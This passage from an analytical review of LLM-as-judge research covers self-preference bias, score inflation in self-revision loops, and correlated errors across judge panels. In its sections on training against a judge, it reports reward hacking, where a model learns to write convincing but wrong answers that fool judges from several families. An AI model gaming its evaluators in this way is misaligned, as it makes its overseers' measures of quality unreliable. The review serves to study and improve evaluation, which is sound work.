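On the self-bias view, a model overrates its work at least partly because the work is its own. A simpler explanation is that the model may write better answers than its rivals and score them accordingly. Another is that it may judge hard questions so poorly that it would overrate any model's answer to them. In the experiments that try to separate these explanations, judges assess finished texts once, so the results can show whether a preference exists and how large it is, but not whether it grows with revision.

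### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, its own and one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

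All three models also preferred their own summaries, and differences in quality can't fully explain this. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. If both models judged quality alike, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time, and the two shares would add up to 100%. The actual shares added up to more than 100% for every pair of models.

Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers suspect that recognition causes preference but accept that a correlation can't prove it. The training also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could have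 moved both measures together.

Revision loops usually show the judge one text at a time, which makes it harder for the judge to recognise its own writing. In that format, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart with any real accuracy, and it still rarely identified a summary as its own, even when it had written it.

### Preferring predictable text

A judge might favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Their measure is perplexity. For a text of N words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), it is

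exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to word i after reading the words before it. The lower the perplexity, the more predictable the text. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model wrote it by choosing words it found probable.

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They could measure perplexity for six open models acting as judges. Four of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than human voters did. When pairs of answers had similar differences in perplexity, it made little difference to four of the six whether one of the answers was their own.

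The paper's headline figure is for GPT-4, whose perplexities the researchers could not obtain. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52.0 percentage points was the largest self-preference among eight judges. It probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of these 2,238 comparisons. When one model's answers are usually better, the few votes against it will include a high share of close calls and careless votes, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with many of them.

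Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether predictability could explain this preference, using four families of open models. Each same-family answer came from a model of a different size than the judge, so no judge saw its own output. Answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges of their own family than from other judges. Judges also assigned about twice as much probability per word to same-family answers. Adjusting for this difference in probability reduced the family effect by 61%, but the remaining effect was still statistically significant.

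*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also found that predictability only partly explains judges' preferences. When a judge compared answers in different languages, its preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer if the alternative was in Chinese than if it was also in English.

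### Better answers and weak judges

A model that writes well should often prefer its own work, so a study has to account for quality before calling that preference a bias. When Awuni and colleagues compared a judge's support for its own model family's answers with its support for other families' answers, Qwen looked strongly biased (16 points) and Yi looked unbiased (−0.4 points), because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When they compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, the bias was 7.6 points for both.

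*Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with the problem by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for true quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

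Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, 96.6% of the largest Qwen model's votes for itself were correct. This is only weak evidence that the model judges well, because a strong model usually has the right answer and would score well even if it always voted for itself.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own wrong answer against a correct one, it still chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions, compared with 55% and 52% across all comparisons. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. They found that it was worse in stronger models, though those models made fewer mistakes.

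Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that a model that fails a question may be unable to judge any answer to it. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and leaves the better answer in place. If the judge votes for the other model's mistake just as often, the problem is poor judgment, not self-preference. The bias is the difference

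s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer),

where s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the better one.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to experiments from four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty.

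That percentage makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is. A judge that guessed at random would choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the calculation would count all of those votes as self-preference explained by the control. The remaining difference in percentage points is more informative. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Small samples also explain some of the lost significance. Qwen2.5-7B showed a difference of 9.4 points in mathematics, but from only 29 questions (p = 0.051).

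The remaining difference could also arise because a judge repeats its mistake when it checks a problem, and so agrees with its own wrong answer and rejects a different wrong answer. But Roytburg and colleagues got consistent, though noisier, results when they used only responses that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

With the control applied to the summaries where this research began, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so the result depends on its judgement, but it seriously challenges the earlier finding about GPT-4. The control also cast doubt on a proposed remedy, having judges reason at length before voting. Chen and colleagues had found that this reduced harmful self-preference, but with the control the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges favoured themselves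 more when they reasoned at length.

### The preference that remains

Newer experiments still find self-preference, though not in every model. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check. The researchers measured how often each judge passed a criterion that an output had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

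On programming problems, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but its ratio was 20. Strong models make subtler mistakes, so the researchers also grouped the programs by how often the 12 judges misjudged them. The ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. On tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed, the ratio was between 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

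This still may not be favouritism. GPT-5 presumably avoids or fixes the bugs it can detect before it submits a program, so the bugs that remain are mostly ones it can't detect. Another model's program hasn't been screened by GPT-5 in this way. Grouping programs by their difficulty for all the judges doesn't remove this effect, because a bug can be hard for GPT-5 in particular to detect. In a revision loop where GPT-5 is both writer and judge, it would miss the same bugs in both roles.

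Evidence from nine open models in the same study favours recognition over predictability as the explanation. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for the rest. The ratio was still 1.48 among the most predictable quarter of outputs. But recognition made little difference on instruction-following tasks (1.16 against 1.09).

The study also covered medical conversations, using a majority vote of five models as the reference. GPT-5 favoured its own outputs by 4 to 5 points out of 100 beyond its general leniency, and the smallest Gemma model favoured its own by nearly 11. Both Llama judges, however, wrongly passed their own outputs less often than other models'.

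Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a more uniform preference in current models. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order and without names. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven. Both ranks are for the same answer, so its quality cancels out. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

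| Judge | Average rank of its answers, all judges | Positions higher in its own ranking | Own score minus others' scores (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
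| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The last two columns differ because some judges mark more harshly than others. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, but still ranked them well above most other models' answers.

The average of 1.22 also counts some of the bias twice. If a judge moves its own answer up by x positions, the other seven answers in its ranking move down by x/7 on average. Each answer is raised by its own judge and lowered by the others, so the measured average is x + x/7. Setting this equal to 1.22 gives an average promotion of about 1.07 positions, which is still substantial.

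The judges still preferred their own answers by 1.26 positions when they ranked a sample without the five scoring criteria, so the preference did not depend on those criteria. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the study does not establish who is right when a judge disagrees with the other seven. That judge may have better medical judgment. A model may also write and judge by the same standards, and would then prefer its own answers because they meet those standards, whether or not it recognised them as its own.

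Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that judges did not consistently favour their own answers. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A choice counted only if the judge picked the same answer in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. The baseline for each judge was how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. If the two scoring models overrated Claude's answers, Claude could have been right to prefer the alternatives. But the results vary too much between models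 to support a general rule that models favour themselves.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having models judge selections of sentences that none of them had written. Ten models each chose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and repeated this 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The models' choices differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

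Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. After allowing for the quality of each model's selections and how harshly each judge scored, the advantage was 0.18 points. It disappeared when the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

The judges then saw selections labelled either "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher with the "own" label, whether or not it was true. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. In a second test, on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 on a ten-point scale. It raised marks for novelty but lowered those for feasibility.

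Naming the models has a less consistent effect. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 positions. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on pairs of summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary wrongly labelled as theirs in one collection of articles, but the swap had no clear effect in the other. The effect may vary because a model can use a product name to identify its own text only if it has learned to connect that name with itself.

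Someone building a revision loop can avoid the label effect by not telling the judge that it wrote the draft, as in the essay experiment.

### Fixed preference and rising scores

A fixed preference is a constant bias, so it cancels out of score inflation, but a preference for certain features of a text may not. Let Sₜ be the judge's score after round t and Qₜ the true quality on the same scale. Let c be a fixed bonus for the judge's own text, and let Pₜ measure how closely the text matches what the judge favours, such as predictable wording, with weight k. In a simple model,

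Sₜ = Qₜ + c + kPₜ.

If the same model wrote every version, the inflation is k(Pₜ − P₀), so the score rises more than quality only if revision makes the text more like what the judge favours. The single-pass experiments suggest that k is above zero for predictability in many judges, but they can't show whether P rises because they don't follow a text through revision.

A fixed bonus does matter if someone else wrote the first version. It then raises the score once, when the author model first revises the text, and adds nothing further in later revisions. This could have happened in the essay experiment, which began with students' work, but the fresh judge's marks suggest that any bonus there was small. A fixed bonus could also explain the result of Xu and colleagues' paraphrase test, in which the models rewrote another system's translations, so the test is weaker evidence that bias would keep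 growing over further rewrites.

Ansari and colleagues' method could test this directly in a loop. At each round, the in-loop judge and several outside models would score the same text. The gap between their scores would widen if the judge's preference grew and stay level if it did not. The closest existing evidence comes from the same study, in which each model also played the physician in 200 simulated consultations. Judges ranked these after two, four, six and eight turns, and placed their own model's consultations 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 positions higher than outside judges did. The differences between lengths were not statistically significant, so a longer sample of a model's own text did not clearly strengthen the preference. However, the models were continuing a conversation rather than rewriting it in response to a judge.

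## Do judges from other model families give inflated scores too?

A developer who suspects self-preference can use a model from another company as the judge. That removes whatever a judge adds for its own text, but not the errors that both models make. A held-out judge can show how much each contributes. If K is the change in its score since round zero, the inflation that comes from the text splits again:

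F − H = (F − K) + (K − H).

F − K is the part of the inflation that appears only in the scores of the author model's own judge, and K − H is the part that also appears in the other judge's scores.

Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* is the fullest attempt to measure how much of the inflation is shared by judges from different model families. Its main experiment trains the model's weights, which a revision loop never changes, so its results apply to revision only by analogy. Zhou also ran selection experiments without training, which are closer to revision.

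### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without an answer key. Training then made it more likely to write the kind of answer it had accepted. A program checked the final answers against the key, but neither the judge nor the training used the results. Zhou also made the model answer in a terse format with its reasoning switched off, which left plenty of wrong answers to study.

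On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three training runs, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou ran a control that rewarded the model for correct answers instead of for the judge's approval, the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed level, so the inflation came from training on the judge's verdicts.

The gap follows from the judge's two error rates. Let a be the accuracy of the answers, u the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate) and v the share of right answers that it rejects (its false-negative rate). The pass rate is a(1 − v) + (1 − a)u, and subtracting a leaves

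gap = (1 − a)u − av.

Before training, the judge accepted a share u = 0.651 of wrong answers and rejected a share v = 0.036 of right ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.507. After training, in one of the three runs, u was 0.906 and v was almost unchanged at 0.035, which gives a gap of about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over all three runs. Nearly all the growth came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

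Training made the wrong answers more convincing. On a sample of 128 questions, an untrained copy of the judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers written after training, against 65% of those written before. The later answers were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Training could also have made the judge more lenient, since the same model wrote and judged the answers, but that would not have affected the untrained copy.

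The 0.735 gap overstates the inflation from training, which is only about 0.23, because the gap was already 0.507 at the start. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, so the largest possible gap is small for an accurate model. When Zhou let the same model reason at length, its accuracy before training was 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086.

### The same answers, judged by other models

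Zhou then gave the answers to other judges without any further training. The table covers one of the three runs. The last column combines the error rates with the accuracy figures to estimate how much each judge's overall pass rate rose.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise in overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the writer's own model) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 20 points |
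| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 15 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 5 points |
| Panel (Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept) | 43.8% | 55.2% | 7 points |

Accuracy barely moved, so almost all of each rise is inflation. Larger Qwen judges shared most of it, Gemma a little over half, and Llama about a quarter. Using a judge from another family therefore reduced the inflation but didn't eliminate it. Gemma's rise was limited partly because it already accepted three quarters of the wrong answers at the start.

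This run was also Llama's best. The panel accepts an answer only if Llama does, and it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across all three runs, so Llama must have accepted at least 65% on average.

The errors also carried over in the other direction, from Gemma to Qwen. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B as writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat, and did not rise in the other two. When a Qwen judge graded the answers from three of the runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 34.5% to 61.7% and 63.8% in two inflated runs and fell to 31.0% in one that had not inflated. Training therefore made the answers more likely to fool Qwen only in the runs where it had also inflated Gemma's scores.

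Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found much less transfer between some judges. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models against several fixed judges and measured how far each judge was fooled as

(u₁ − u₀)/(1 − u₀),

where u₀ and u₁ are the shares of wrong answers it accepted before and after. A value of 1 means that the judge ended up accepting everything. Wrong answers that had fooled a Qwen2.5-1.5B judge hardly fooled Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 0.05 for one writer and −0.18 for the other. Answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 judges did somewhat better, at 0.07 to 0.36. On the same measure, Zhou's Llama judge scores 0.17 in the run above and Gemma 0.65.

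Sharing a family with the writer did not make a judge easier to fool either. Both writers were Qwen models, but among the judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters that Wang used in training, Qwen reached only 0.37, compared with 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The Qwen judge had also been the best of the three at telling right answers from wrong before training. That ability probably matters more than model family when a developer chooses a new judge.

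### Why a panel of three still accepted 55%

A panel that requires unanimity is at least as strict as its strictest member, which was Llama, and Llama accepted 56.8% of the wrong answers. The other two judges each accepted more than 90%, so they made the panel only slightly stricter. If the three had erred independently, the panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Shared errors account for the difference between that and the actual 55%, but most of the failure comes from the weakness of the individual judges. The panel also accepted only 64% of the right answers.

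Zhou argues that no ordinary panel can escape an error that all its members share. Suppose every judge responds to one thing, how plausible a wrong answer looks, written s. Judge i accepts with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and apart from s the judges err independently. Take any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can't turn acceptance into rejection. The panel's chance of accepting then never falls as s rises, and it is at least

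q₁(s) × q₂(s) × … × qₙ(s).

If training makes answers so plausible that every qᵢ approaches 1, the product approaches 1 and the panel accepts too.

The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on every judge becoming almost certain to accept a given wrong answer. If each of ten judges accepted it with probability 0.57, the product would be about 0.004, and the guarantee would be almost meaningless. The conclusion no longer follows if even one judge keeps rejecting convincing errors.

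It is also doubtful that all judges respond to a single signal. In the run shown above, Llama accepted 75% of the right answers before training and 65% afterwards, while accepting more of the wrong ones. If training had made answers look more plausible to every judge, Llama should have accepted more of both. There were only about 270 right answers, so some of the fall may be due to chance, but the weak transfer Wang found also suggests that judges respond partly to different things.

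However, the models Zhou tested shared a weakness. When the panel's verdict was the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. For a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel, the share rose from 56% to 85%. That judge came from a family already on the panel, so the result doesn't show how a judge from a fourth family would have behaved.

### How often different models make the same mistake

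A panel's value depends on how independent its members' errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared errors more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Using a model's own answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the mistakes they shared with it were marked correct.

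Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human labels set the correct answer. A standard formula says how many independent votes N correlated ones are worth, where r is the average correlation between the judges' errors:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different model families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Human panels did better, with ten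 human votes worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets.

More recent models don't look more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. They were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models, so adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone, which suggests that independent votes are of limited use if they are often wrong.

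These correlations may be too high for the most accurate judges, because a wrong label in the data counts as a shared mistake for every judge that got the item right. If 18 of the 400 pairs in that test had the wrong label, and judges with a measured accuracy of 92% otherwise erred independently, their errors would still correlate at about 0.54. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had a small effect, but they tested this on open judges that were wrong more than a third of the time, and a few bad labels barely change the correlation when there are so many real mistakes.

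There is also evidence that mixing models can help. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between different models picked better answers than verification by a single model. This held on all seven benchmarks when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the candidates, and the gain came from less correlated errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing families under a shared prompt was not enough to make errors independent. Both results can hold, because judges with partly correlated errors can still beat a single judge. Judging is harder when an author model has already revised the text to satisfy a judge. When a panel's members are likely to miss the same factual error, *JuryProbe* (2026) doesn't rely on their agreement and checks the panel's riskier approvals against evidence.

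### Picking the best of sixteen programs

Zhou's selection experiments don't change any model weights. The judge chooses among finished versions, much as it does in a revision loop that keeps the highest-scored draft. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself, and hidden tests checked which ones worked. With one program per problem, the share of programs the judge passed was 20 points higher than the share that worked. When the judge picked from 16, the gap was 59 points, though the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

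This is partly because a judge that accepts 45% of wrong programs will usually accept at least one of sixteen candidates. The chosen programs were hardly better, which is more surprising because in a separate check this judge accepted about 88% of working programs. It probably had the weakness that Landesberg found in GPT-5, which was worse at ranking answers to the same prompt. In Landesberg's example, four candidates have a true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the candidate it chooses has a true quality of only 0.74 on average.

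Judges from other families also overrated their own picks from these programs, except for Llama with a strict instruction. The difference was 52 points for Gemma. For Llama, it was −11 with the strict instruction and +72 with a lenient one, so the wording of the instruction mattered more than the family. But the picks were each judge's own, so these figures don't show whether one judge would also overrate another's picks.

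The check on single programs provides better evidence. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accepted the same 16.4% of wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The strictest of the three accepted 25.7% by itself, well above the panel's rate, so this panel helped more than the mathematics panel, even though two of its members were Qwen models.

### Making the judge answer first

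Zhou found a way to make a judge reject nearly all wrong answers. On the 128-question sample, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when a prompt told it to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject when uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% when a second prompt made it write down its own answer first, with the answer being judged still in view, and an answer counted as accepted only if the two matched.

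Zhou attributes the contrast to anchoring, in which a judge is biased towards the answer it is shown unless it has already settled on its own. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The first judge's false-positive rate was 71.9%, so it can't have been comparing answers with an independent solution.

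The judge may not have produced a solution at all under the first prompt, since its standard reply gave the score before the explanation. If the first prompt kept that order, the judge had to score the answer before doing any working, and the experiment mostly shows that working through the problem helps. The remedy for a developer is the same, but the result would be weaker evidence that seeing the answer misleads the judge.

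Answering first also requires a judge that can solve the problems the author model got wrong. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these problems as a judge, but the terse format limited it to about 20% as a writer. An ordinary revision loop doesn't restrict the writer this way, so a model in both roles would often fail on the same problems and could repeat its own mistake when judging. On the programming problems, answering first increased the smallest judge's overrating from 59 to 64 points, but reduced it from 38 to 23 for a judge nearly five times as large.

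Essays have no direct equivalent because they have no final answer to match. A judge could write its own essay first, but two good essays on the same subject may have nothing in common, so scoring a draft by its similarity to the judge's essay would reward the judge's own habits. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric instead, but the college essay experiment already used a fixed rubric, and its in-loop scores still rose. Even with a rubric, the judge must decide whether a paragraph shows deep reflection, and it can get that wrong. Committing first could work for parts of an essay that have definite answers, such as dates or whether a quotation appears in its source.

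### Revision loops with a different judge

No published study of a revision loop appears to have changed only the judge's model family while tracking both the judge's scores and an independent measure of quality. Alexander varied the grader across 49 pairings of writers and graders, but the marks were for different projects, each revised for its own grader, so a higher mark could mean a more lenient grader or a better project. Kim had GPT and Claude judges rescore tables from a Gemini revision loop, but those judges never guided a revision.

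Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, ran a revision loop with judges from two model families. In their test of instruction following, feedback from a judge that couldn't see the instructions cut the share of requirements met from 84% to 70%, and a judge from the second family also made results worse. The test measured requirements met, not the judges' scores, so it shows that switching families doesn't fix bad feedback but leaves open whether it prevents score inflation.

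In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the critic within one model family at a time, keeping the writer and reviser fixed. With Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, results on making code faster varied by 4 points across critics and by 50 across revisers. Revision with even the smallest critic beat revision without criticism. If the critic's size affects the finished work so little, using a critic from another family may not change it much either, though its scores could still differ.

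Judges from different model families gave very different scores in *STRIVE* (2026), a study of how well models write and assess text of varying plausibility. When two commercial models did the writing, a GPT judge passed 28.3% of the outputs from a single-pass method and 74.8% from an iterative one, while a Qwen judge passed 51.7% and 48.7%. The GPT judge seems to have supplied the feedback in those runs. If so, scores rose only with the judge whose feedback guided the revisions. Across all six writers, including the open models that received feedback from the Qwen judge, the Qwen judge's pass rate rose from about 37% to at least 65%. The two judges may simply have had different standards, and their scores alone can't establish which was more accurate.

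## How scores depend on what the judge is shown

What a judge is shown can affect its accuracy more than which model does the judging. Kumar and colleagues had three commercial models check 1,100 claims, with and without the documents meant to support them. The most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Their measure averages the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

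In a revision loop, a judge's verdict on the same text can depend on whether it sees the source or instructions that the text must follow, and whether it sees the history of the loop. If the judge compares two versions, their order or a label may also affect which one it picks.

### Missing instructions and sources

In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an assistant retrieved three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply, which reads as careful and honest, found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it objected, because the first one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

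Kumar and colleagues then tested what happens when a model revises on the advice of such a judge. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, answered prompts from IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions include requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticised each answer, and the model that wrote the answer revised it. The revising model always had the full instructions, while the judge had them in one condition and saw only the answer in another. The study also included a revision-only control and a condition in which the checking program listed the unmet requirements.

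They ran similar loops on questions with a source text, which the judge didn't see, and on school arithmetic, where the judge didn't see the problem statement. The table gives the share of requirements met or answers correct after one round.

| | Instruction following | Questions with a source | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
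| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Verdict from the checker or answer key | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, when the author models followed comments from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they fixed 90 unmet requirements and broke 331 that their answers had already met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. Following the judge therefore fixed no more requirements than revising without comments, and broke about six times as many. The judge had complained about 185 of the 331 broken requirements, even though the answers met them. Edits aimed at something else broke the other 146.

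Rewriting alone raised the share of requirements met by 2.5 percentage points, but rewriting with the judge's comments lowered it by 14.5, so the comments accounted for a 17-point drop. This is evidence against needless rewriting as a general explanation for falling quality.

The damage also grew over three rounds on a subset of 300 answers, with the share falling from 0.851 to 0.731, 0.706 and then 0.683. The revision-only control gained 5.9 points in the first round but ended at 0.899, so it must have lost about a point over the next two. The loop whose judge saw the instructions gained 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points in successive rounds, and the share reached 0.931 with the checker's list.

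In a more realistic test than hiding the user's whole request, the judge saw the request but not the checkable requirements, as if a developer had put them in a system prompt (standing instructions kept apart from the user's message). The share of requirements met still fell by 8.0 points, as revision fixed 28 requirements and broke 66. Two reruns gave falls of 8.0 and 8.4 points. But when the judge saw a random 63% of the requirements, the share met rose by 4.2 points, almost as much as when it saw them all.

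The results on the other two tasks are less clear. On questions with a source, answers got slightly worse with the uninformed judge, but they also got slightly worse in the control, so the judge's comments may not have added to the loss. In arithmetic, the control, a bare instruction to revise, did by far the most damage, spoiling 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check an answer against its instructions by rereading them, but has nothing similar to consult after finishing a calculation. A simpler explanation may be that the control sent every solution back for revision, while a judge sent back only those it found fault with, so even a poor judge protected the correct solutions it approved.

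Access to the relevant material made a bigger difference when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. Without the material, its comments lowered results by 9.2 points on instruction following, 7.3 on questions with a source and 3.7 on arithmetic. With the material, they raised results by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, respectively. Gemini's comments gave no clear gain on questions with a source or arithmetic even with the material, so a judge needs the relevant information but also has to use it well. Gemini wrongly flagged about half of the satisfied requirements even when it could read the instructions.

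Kumar and colleagues think the harm depends mainly on how many of a judge's complaints are correct. They proposed this explanation after an earlier prediction failed, and their later tests of it compared only three conditions per task. But it also fits the finding that the loss shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8 when the author model acted only on the uninformed judge's most serious complaint.

Extra material can also mislead a judge. When Gemini checked news summaries without the article, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences. With the article it flagged 31%, but with the article and a good human-written summary it flagged 70%. It seems to have treated a point missing from the human summary as an error, although two good summaries can include different points. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped.

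These results are evidence that quality fell, but not that scores rose. Kumar and colleagues assessed the revisions with a program or an answer key, helped by a small language-comparison model on the questions with a source, and did not track the judge's scores from round to round. The uninformed judge's scores may have stayed low throughout, since it readily found faults. But on instruction following, true quality fell so far that even an unchanged score would have amounted to inflation.

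### When the new version comes second

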